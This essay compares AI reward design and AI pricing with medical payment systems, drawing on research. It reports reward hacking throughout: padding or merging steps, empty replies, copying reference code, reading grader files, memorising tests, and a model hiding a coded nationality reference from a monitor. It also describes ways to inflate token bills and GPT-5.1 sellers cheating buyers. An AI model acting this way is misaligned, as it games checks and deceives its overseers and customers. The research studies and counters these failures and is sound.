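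The model had learned to think about problems without solving them. In this method, a step gets credit for its own score and the scores of all later steps. One solution began with three steps of general thinking, which the judge scored highly, and later went wrong. The thinking steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the first wrong step received −1.07. Training therefore made the model more likely to produce general thinking and less likely to attempt a solution.

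The remedy was to base the credit on the worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing. Under this rule, twelve steps scored 0.9 receive no more credit than four such steps. The researchers used a smoother version of the rule in practice. In the solution that went wrong, all nine steps became less likely, and the probability of the first wrong step fell the most.

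With this minimum-score rule, the model averaged 49.3 percent on the five tests, slightly more than the 48.3 percent with an outcome reward. It also needed about 30 percent as many training rounds to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At about round 270, the judge's scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you" or with nothing. The judge scored each step without seeing whether anything followed, so it did not mark these replies as wrong. Summing the scores had encouraged too many steps, whereas the minimum rule let the model avoid mistakes by attempting nothing, a weakness similar to that of capitation.

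### Nineteen steps become thirty-nine

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found both splitting and merging. They trained the same small maths model on 17,000 problems, with 16 solutions to each. Their judge, built from a 14-billion-parameter model, checked the steps and then judged the whole solution.

In one version, the verdict counted for 60 percent of the reward and the share of correct steps for 40 percent. Solutions grew longer during training, a pattern the researchers call step inflation. The model took 19 steps to solve one problem at round 80 and 39 steps at round 270. By then it was spreading simple additions over several steps.

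On problems the model cannot solve, it may mainly learn to split steps. In the invented example, splitting raises the share of correct steps from 0.75 to 0.90, which adds only 0.06 to this reward. But suppose the model writes just two solutions to a hard problem, both wrong, and they earn 0.30 and 0.36. The formula turns these rewards into −1 and +1, the same values it would give if one solution were right and the other wrong.

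A second version produced the opposite behaviour, step reduction. Each correct step earned 1 divided by the number of steps, so a correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1. The model began putting its whole solution into a single step, which could earn 1. The judge still tried to assess that step in parts, but it usually approved the first part, so the model received the credit.

Step-by-step checking was still useful. When the judge commented on each step but only its final verdict determined the reward, the model averaged 47.4 percent on six maths tests, compared with 43.9 percent when an answer key determined the reward. Similarly, a payer might learn more by having an expert read the whole medical record than by paying for each entry in it. The experiments all used small models and maths problems, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other work.

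Per-step rewards depend on how well the judge can recognise a good step. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes a judge that awarded 0.973 to a step with an impossible condition, that a number be at least 5 and at most −5. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many kinds of step reward on logic and algebra problems without finding one that worked. Even the plausible ones suited only one type of problem.

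### When only the result counts

An outcome reward removes the incentive to add unnecessary steps or split one step into several. It also lets the model find a method that no judge would have thought of. Where an answer key or a test exists, nobody has to decide what counts as a good step.

The disadvantage of rewarding only results is that a nearly correct solution earns as little as nonsense. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics chips. Many of the programs needed only a small fix to run but scored zero, and the reward stopped rising after about 50 rounds.

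A correct result can also come from bad reasoning, just as a healthy mother and baby can follow an unnecessary caesarean. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied models that choose the better of two responses. When leading models chose correctly, their stated reasons were flawed 20 to 30 percent of the time. A guess between two options is right half the time. Correct answers with flawed reasons were very rare in maths problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

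The more serious problem is that a model can satisfy the checker without doing the task. In the graphics-chip experiment, each task came with a slow reference program, and the model had to write a faster one that gave the same output. A small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, often produced the correct output by copying the reference program or calling it from inside its own.

Baronio and colleagues explain that this happens mostly when the task is too hard for the model. If none of the programs it writes itself work, the copied program may be the only one of the 16 with a positive score, and the formula then gives it the largest possible boost. They switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which copied less crudely. It rewrote the easy parts of a program and used the existing software for the part worth speeding up. They then gave a score of zero to any program that used that software's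 functions.

With these checks and several attempts at each task, the model produced correct programs for 82 percent of the tasks, up from 56 percent. Outcome rewards can therefore work well, but only after someone has found and blocked each trick.

A judge that gives one verdict on the whole answer can also be tricked. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to follow its failed solution with an unrelated problem it could solve. The judge assessed the second problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real tests fell almost to zero. Rules on the answer's format stopped this.

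### Do current models take such shortcuts?

In tests published in 2026, many leading models hacked their rewards, but the rates depended heavily on the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-style computing tasks that they could solve honestly. When asked to search a large log file for certain entries, OpenAI's o3 found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

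Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *BAITBENCH*. They asked seven AI agents to build prediction models and planted a shortcut in the data. In one task, the same users appeared in both the practice data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's past results instead of learning to predict them. This raises the public score but does not work for new users. Agents exploited shortcuts in 57.1 percent of runs, and the rate ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

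The agents were told to maximise the public score, but that instruction does not seem to fully explain the shortcuts. In half of the runs the instructions also warned against them, and this lowered the rate of hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. In most of the hacked runs, six of the seven agents also named the shortcut or questioned their own method.

Warnings had more effect in a test by Anthropic. According to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5 percent of coding problems that had no honest solution, and on 20 percent when the instructions forbade cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent without the warning and 37.5 percent with it.

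Visible tests can miss more failures in larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write whole programs, such as a database, and gave them tests for each feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had simply memorised the test inputs.

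Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking, because an agent may honestly try to build a database and fail to make its parts work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits with lack of skill being part of the cause. The harm to the customer is the same either way, since the visible tests overstate how good the program is.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, the most recent of these tests, Gui (2026) gave current coding models 20 difficult repairs to make to large public software projects. Gui had removed the later versions that contained the solutions, so cheating could not succeed. Nearly every model searched for the solution anyway, first in the project's history and then elsewhere on the computer. They rarely did so on easy problems. Some of the searches that Gui counts as severe, such as listing the installed software, could also be ordinary troubleshooting,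 so the study is better evidence that the behaviour is widespread than of how often it occurs.

None of these tests involved training the models, so they cannot show that outcome rewards caused the behaviour. Gui believes that models learned it from training tasks in which the solution was available, and *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures something similar. Thaman's comparison of two models trained from the same starting model gives this explanation some support. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, exploited the task in 13.9 percent of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained mainly to imitate good answers, did so in 0.6 percent. However, the two models' training also differed in other ways.

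Better checking helps whatever the cause. When Thaman closed off the shortcuts, for example by removing the grader's files, exploits fell by 87.7 percent and the models completed as many tasks as before.

### Combining steps and results

Developers have tried several ways to combine rewards per step with rewards per result. Each has a rough counterpart in medicine and requires the judge to be able to check something different.

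| Design | Closest medical counterpart | What the judge must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Add step scores and a score for the result | Mixed payment | Every step, and the result for at least some problems |
| Give step credit only if the result is correct | A subsidy that depends on a test result | Every step and every result |
| Subtract a penalty for length | Making the doctor bear part of the cost | Only the length, but the developer has to know how much is reasonable |
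| Approve each step by its likely value | Approval before treatment | Where a step is likely to lead, before anyone knows the result |

The first design can work even if the developer knows few of the answers. Cheng and colleagues combined the minimum-score rule with an answer key for a tenth of their problems. Training remained stable, and the average score rose from 49.3 to 53.3 percent. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the five tests, so the stability is the more convincing result. The answer key and the minimum-score rule each limit the damage the other would do alone, as do the two parts of Ellis and McGuire's mixed payment.

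But a simple sum can fail if points for good behaviour are easier to earn than a correct answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward was still rising at round 1,302 while accuracy fell, because the model was earning points for behaviour without solving more problems. Baronio and colleagues had the same trouble when they gave credit for programs that merely compiled. Their models produced programs that compiled but did not work, as multitask theory predicts when one part of a job is easier to reward.

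*What Broke & Why* recommends giving the behaviour points only when the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues used such a rule to train their models that compare two responses:

reward = 0 if the choice is wrong, and 1 + λ × (score for the reasons) if it is right.

The score for the reasons is 1 if they match the main points of a human expert's critique and 0 otherwise, and λ is at most 1. Models trained this way chose the better response more often than models trained on the choice alone. *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplies the reasoning score by the answer score, so the product is zero if either score is zero. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter rule that rewards a correct answer only if every step is also correct.

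This condition prevents a model from gaining reward just for steps that look good, but the model can still gain reward by padding its solutions if the developer sums the step scores. A correct solution in twelve steps then gets three times the reward of the same solution in four. Wang and colleagues avoid this by capping the bonus at λ. The condition also gives no credit for progress on problems the model cannot yet solve.

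Baronio and colleagues rewarded failed attempts that led to successful ones. Their model had four attempts at each program, and only correct programs scored. The reward for each attempt was its own score plus 40 percent of the next attempt's score, 16 percent of the one after that, and so on. If the first attempt fails but the next two score 0.8 and 1.5, the first receives 0.32 + 0.24 = 0.56 from them. This reward is a sum, like the one that made Cheng and colleagues' training collapse, but the number of attempts was fixed, so the model could not increase its reward by adding attempts.

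A length penalty discourages extra steps, as capitation discourages extra treatment, and it carries a risk similar to undertreatment. Suppose each step scores 0.9 and a correct result adds 1 point. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, each extra step still gains 0.4, so the model keeps padding. With a penalty of 1, each step loses 0.1. Solving a problem that needs four steps still earns 0.6, but solving one that needs twelve earns −0.2, so the model would score higher by writing nothing. Baronio and colleagues tried a length penalty and found that it made their model worse.

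### Judging a step before its result is known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address tricks that take more than one step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for later rewards, so a model can learn to use early steps to set up an easy score later. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes this credit and gives each step only its own immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer, a person or another model, must not base that estimate on what happened afterwards.

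In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward for correct tests and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass, such as tests that all had the same answer.

Suppose, for example, that easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct, and that the program then earns 1 point on the easy tests but only 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing with both rewards, so easy tests earn 2 points and thorough ones 1.6. Under MONA, the program's score does not count towards the tests. If the overseer rates the usefulness of easy tests at 0.2 and of thorough ones at 0.8, easy tests earn 1.2 points and thorough ones 1.8.

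The model trained with MONA scored lower on tests it wrote itself than the ordinarily trained model did, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it had not written. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications before deciding on them, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training led the model to hide a coded reference to the nationality in its summary, while MONA did not. When the researchers let MONA's approval reward depend on actual results, the model could again learn multi-step tricks.

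MONA resembles Medicare's advance approval of treatments more than mixed payment, except that the overseer earns nothing by refusing. It does not prevent tricks that succeed in a single step, such as flattering a user. It can also stop a model from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 but proposed it for more capable ones. Even then, the overseer has to recognise a useful step. An overseer who cannot tell thorough tests from easy ones will approve both equally, so training will not favour the thorough ones.

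## Should users pay for AI services by the token or by the result?

Most companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, which is a word, part of a word or symbol that the model reads or writes. This is a kind of fee-for-service, so the seller earns more when the model uses more tokens. Like a patient, the buyer has trouble judging whether she needed everything she paid for. She sees the answer but not how the model divided it into tokens, and some models also write long reasoning that she pays for but never sees. Even if she could count every token, she would not know whether a shorter attempt would have done as well.

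In the language of credence goods, an AI company overcharges if it bills for tokens the model never produced, and overtreats if the model produces tokens the buyer doesn't need. It can also undertreat by secretly running a cheaper model than the one the buyer chose.

### Billing more tokens for the same text

The same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The company could report four tokens instead, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge the buyer twice as much for the same word.

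A suspicious buyer might demand to see how likely the model was to choose each token. Models often choose from a shortlist of the likeliest next tokens, so an odd split would stand out. The researchers proved that no fast method can be expected to find the longest split that would pass this test, but a dishonest company could still overcharge with a shorter one. It could use the researchers' method, which splits a few tokens, checks whether the model could have produced the result, and reports the true count if it could not.

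They tested this on answers to 600 prompts. With a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the bill by up to 11.2 percent when the shortlist covered 99 percent of the probability. With shorter shortlists covering 95 and 90 percent, it raised the bill by 1.8 and 0.28 percent. The model ran at a setting that makes its word choice unusually varied, which helps to hide odd splits. The experiment shows what a company could get away with, but it isn't evidence that any company does this.

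Competition may not stop companies from overreporting tokens. A company that charges 20 percent less per token than its rival but reports 25 percent more tokens looks cheaper while earning the same from each answer.

The researchers propose charging by the character. A company that charges $10 per million tokens, and whose tokens average four characters, could instead charge $2.50 per million characters. "Damascus" has eight characters, so it would cost the same as two tokens do now, however the company split it. The researchers proved that when a bill adds up prices for individual tokens, the company can gain from misreporting unless each token's price is the sum of fixed prices for its characters. One drawback is that the company's costs still depend on tokens, so it would earn less on text that needs many tokens per character, and might neglect customers who write in languages where that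 is common.

Their proof also takes the text as given. Under payment per character, a 400-word answer still brings in about twice as much as a 200-word one, so the incentive to be wordy remains. Nobody at the company has to plan the extra length, because training alone can make a model long-winded, as step inflation in maths training showed. A company that profits from the length also has less reason to correct it.

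### Auditing the count

Outside audits can also deter false counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes one method. The auditor sends the company ordinary prompts and records how many tokens it reports for each answer. She then uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text.

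The auditor keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each answer she multiplies it by

1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens),

where λ is a small number that sets how strongly each answer counts. She accuses the company if the score reaches 20. For an honest company the differences average out to zero, and the chance that the score ever gets to 20 is at most one in 20. If a dishonest company adds three tokens to every answer and λ is 0.02, the score grows by 6 percent each time and passes 20 after 52 answers. In the researchers' tests, with several models and ways of cheating, the audit caught the company after fewer than about 70 answers.

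The auditor needs the model's probabilities, which anyone can calculate if the developer has published the model. Otherwise the company has to grant access, perhaps because a law requires it. A company that recognised the auditor's prompts could report its token use honestly for those and cheat everyone else. Even a perfect audit would establish only that the model produced the tokens, not that the user needed them.

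### What should a coding task cost?

Judging whether the tokens were necessary is especially hard when the model works as an agent, taking many steps without supervision. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight leading models of 2025 attempt 500 repairs to real software, four times each. For the same model and repair, the most expensive attempt typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and some attempts used up to 30 times as many as others.

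The extra spending did little to improve accuracy, which rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 repairs that they all failed than on the 230 that they all completed, so a buyer who pays by the token may pay most for work that fails.

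Most of these tokens were input, because an agent rereads the history of its work at every step. Charging by the character for what the model writes would therefore leave most of the bill unchanged.

Expert opinion wouldn't settle whether a bill was reasonable either. Software developers had estimated how long each repair would take a person, but their estimates predicted token use only weakly. About 7 percent of the repairs they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair they expected to take over an hour. The models' own forecasts were no better. They correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most and were usually too low. Two of the models used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the repair.

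Buyers can set a spending limit, but Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Teaming Up with AI* that the agent may then stop halfway, after the buyer has paid for unfinished work. They also suggest that the AI industry may have settled on a poor pricing method simply because early practice became the norm.

### Paying the seller a share of the value

If the buyer pays for results, the company bears the cost of every token, so it has no reason to pad the work but does have a reason to do too little. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a simple contract in which the company receives a fixed share of what the work is worth to the buyer. The buyer can see the quality of the work but not which model or how many tokens the company used.

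The company chooses both to maximise

share × value of the work − cost per token × number of tokens.

Using more tokens improves a model's work, but the gains shrink until the model reaches its limit. Sreenivas and Larson measured this for pairs of models. On secondary-school maths problems, Llama 3.2 1B levels off at 50 percent correct and the larger Llama 3.2 3B at 82 percent. They assumed each token from the larger model costs four times as much as one from the smaller model. The table applies their fitted curves to a buyer for whom a correct answer is worth $1.

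| Company's share | Model it chooses | Tokens per problem | Correct answers | Buyer keeps, per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Smaller | 512 | 43% | 37 cents |
| 30% | Smaller | 657 | 47% | 33 cents |
| 40% | Larger | 610 | 71% | 43 cents |
| 60% | Larger | 696 | 75% | 30 cents |

Raising the share from 14 to 30 percent mostly gives the company extra money, because it keeps using the smaller model. At about 37 percent, the larger model becomes more profitable and accuracy jumps. The buyer does best by offering just enough to cause that switch. A simple learning program that made the company's choices without knowing the curves switched at about 41 percent.

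The company still stops too early. With a 40 percent share, it uses 610 tokens per problem, whereas a buyer who ran the larger model herself at the same cost would use about 800 and solve 78 percent of them. In Ellis and McGuire's model, doctors undertreat patients under a fixed payment for the same reason.

Sreenivas and Larson mostly set the better model's cost at a level where a switch would occur, so their results don't show how often a modest share would be enough in practice. They also assume in their main analysis that checking the work is free. They show that a fixed cost per check would not change the best share to offer, but a high enough one would leave the buyer better off not buying.

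### Checking only when it is worth the cost

A buyer can spend less on checks by inspecting only some of the work closely. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the buyer uses a cheap first signal to decide whether to pay for a proper inspection.

Their first case uses answers to 805 general prompts from three OpenAI models. The buyer wants the company to run GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three. The first signal is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. For the inspection, a person compares the answer with one from another model. The researchers assumed that an answer that wins the comparison is worth $2 to the buyer, then calculated the best contract.

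| Answer | Does the buyer inspect it? | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Long | No | $0.03 |
| Short, and better than the comparison answer | Yes | $0.47 |
| Short, but no better | Yes | $0 |

This works because the cheaper GPT-4o mini tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o. A short answer that also wins the comparison is good evidence that the company used the expensive model. On average, the buyer gains $1.00 per answer after paying for the answer and any inspection, which is 14 percent more than under the best contract that ignores the first signal.

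I doubt this particular contract would work with a real seller. The company in the theoretical model can choose only which of the three AI models to run. A real company could also instruct the cheap model to be brief, and users could then infer little from an answer's length about which model wrote it.

The second case, on software repairs, uses a signal that is harder to fake. The buyer first runs two tests on the company's work and can then pay to run eight more. When tests are cheap, the best contract has the buyer run the eight only if the work passed both of the first two. When tests cost more, the buyer runs the eight only if the work failed both, and when tests are very expensive, the buyer never runs them. The previous section described agents that passed visible tests but failed hidden ones, which is a reason to keep the second set secret.

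In theory, a buyer could cut inspection costs to almost nothing by inspecting rarely and paying much more when the inspected work passes. Instead of inspecting every answer and paying $1 for each good one, she could inspect one in 100 and pay $100 if it is good. The company would expect the same income, and the buyer would save 99 percent of the inspection costs. Inspecting even less often, with a proportionally larger payment, would save more. But few companies would accept such uncertain income, and few buyers could be trusted to make the large payments. Saig and colleagues suggest more practical versions, such as a rule that an inspection can only reduce the payment.

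### Who decides that a query is resolved?

Companies already sell AI by the result in some fields, including customer service. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched an AI agent called Fin in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved query. Under Intercom's published terms as of 2025, a query counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left the conversation without asking for more help.

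Under the second condition, a query counts as a success if the customer says nothing more. Suppose that out of 100 customers, the agent helps 60, another 25 give up and leave without a word, and 15 ask for a person. The seller then bills for 85 queries, which comes to $84.15, or $1.40 for each customer the agent helped. The seller could earn more by improving the answers or by making the button for a human harder to find. A WISeR company gains in a similar way when a doctor gives up after a refusal.

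The business that installs the agent is the buyer, and it may not object much when a customer gives up, because it still saves the wages of a human agent, at least until the customer leaves for a competitor. The customer is best placed to say whether the query was resolved, but she isn't a party to the contract. A better contract could require a survey of a random sample of customers a few days later, or cancel the charge if the same person comes back with the same problem.

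A flat price per resolution also makes easy queries the most profitable. The seller earns 99 cents for resolving either a forgotten password or a disputed insurance claim, so it has a reason to improve the agent on passwords first and hand disputes to a person. This is a mild form of patient selection. It does little harm if the human staff are good at disputes, but a high resolution rate does not prove that the agent can handle disputes itself.

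### Language models as expert sellers

In all these contracts, a company decides how to treat the buyer, but companies may also let a model advise customers, set prices and choose the service. Alexander Erlei and Lukas Meub have used a standard laboratory game about credence goods to test what models do in that position.

Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a big or a small problem, equally likely, and only the sellers know which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and fixes small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes either kind. Sellers post a price for each treatment. A buyer who enters the market pays the price and gains 10 points if the treatment works. A buyer who stays out gets 1.6 points. With no further rules, a seller can give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

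In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play every role. They gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, maximise the combined payoff of seller and buyer, or "only care about fairness". The table shows the results over 16 rounds when buyers could not recognise sellers from one round to the next. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

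| Sellers | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Buyer's income per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 62% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 4% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 6% | 7% | 6.2 |

The sellers received a perfect diagnosis, so honest error cannot explain these rates. Selfish sellers have no reason to overtreat in this game, because they can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The sellers who overtreated were mainly those concerned with fairness, who sometimes used the expensive treatment on small problems.

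The buyers, also GPT-5.1, protected themselves poorly. They paid attention to prices but largely ignored the incentives those prices gave the seller. Competition pushed prices down, so even buyers whom selfish sellers cheated every time could earn more by buying than by staying out of the market. Sellers who maximised the combined payoff lost about 0.8 points a round, which no business could sustain.

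Liability, a rule that the seller must fix the buyer's problem, changed the outcome more reliably than competition did. In single-round games with liability, undertreatment was impossible and every buyer entered the market. But sellers with no objective or a selfish one still overcharged. They set the prices of both treatments at about 8 points, so a buyer with a small problem paid that much for a treatment that cost the seller 2.

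An earlier set of experiments used human buyers. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the seller, with instructions to maximise its owner's payoff. Without liability, the model always gave the cheap treatment, and it charged for the expensive one unless a rule prevented that. Human sellers in the same single-round game overcharged in only 15 to 20 percent of their choices. Buyers seem to have expected this difference, since with no rules in place 66 percent of them approached a human seller but only 44 to 50 percent approached the model. Under liability the gap disappeared, although the model's owners usually kept more of the gains than human sellers did.

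Erlei then let human sellers hand their decisions to the model and choose its objective. Most did, and a small majority of those chose an objective that took the buyer's payoff into account. When there was no liability and buyers could not see the objective, 66 percent of buyers entered the market, which produced 52 percent of the possible gains. When buyers could see the objective, 80 percent entered and the gains rose to 74 percent. Selfish models' share of buyers' choices fell from 53 to 11 percent as buyers moved towards models that maximised the combined payoff.

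Disclosure therefore gave sellers a commercial reason to choose a less selfish objective. When the objective stayed hidden, sellers earned most with a selfish model. But buyers in the experiment could trust the disclosed objective because the researchers made sure the model had been given it. A real company could publish one instruction and give its model another, or train the model to override both, and its customers would be no more able to check this than to count tokens.
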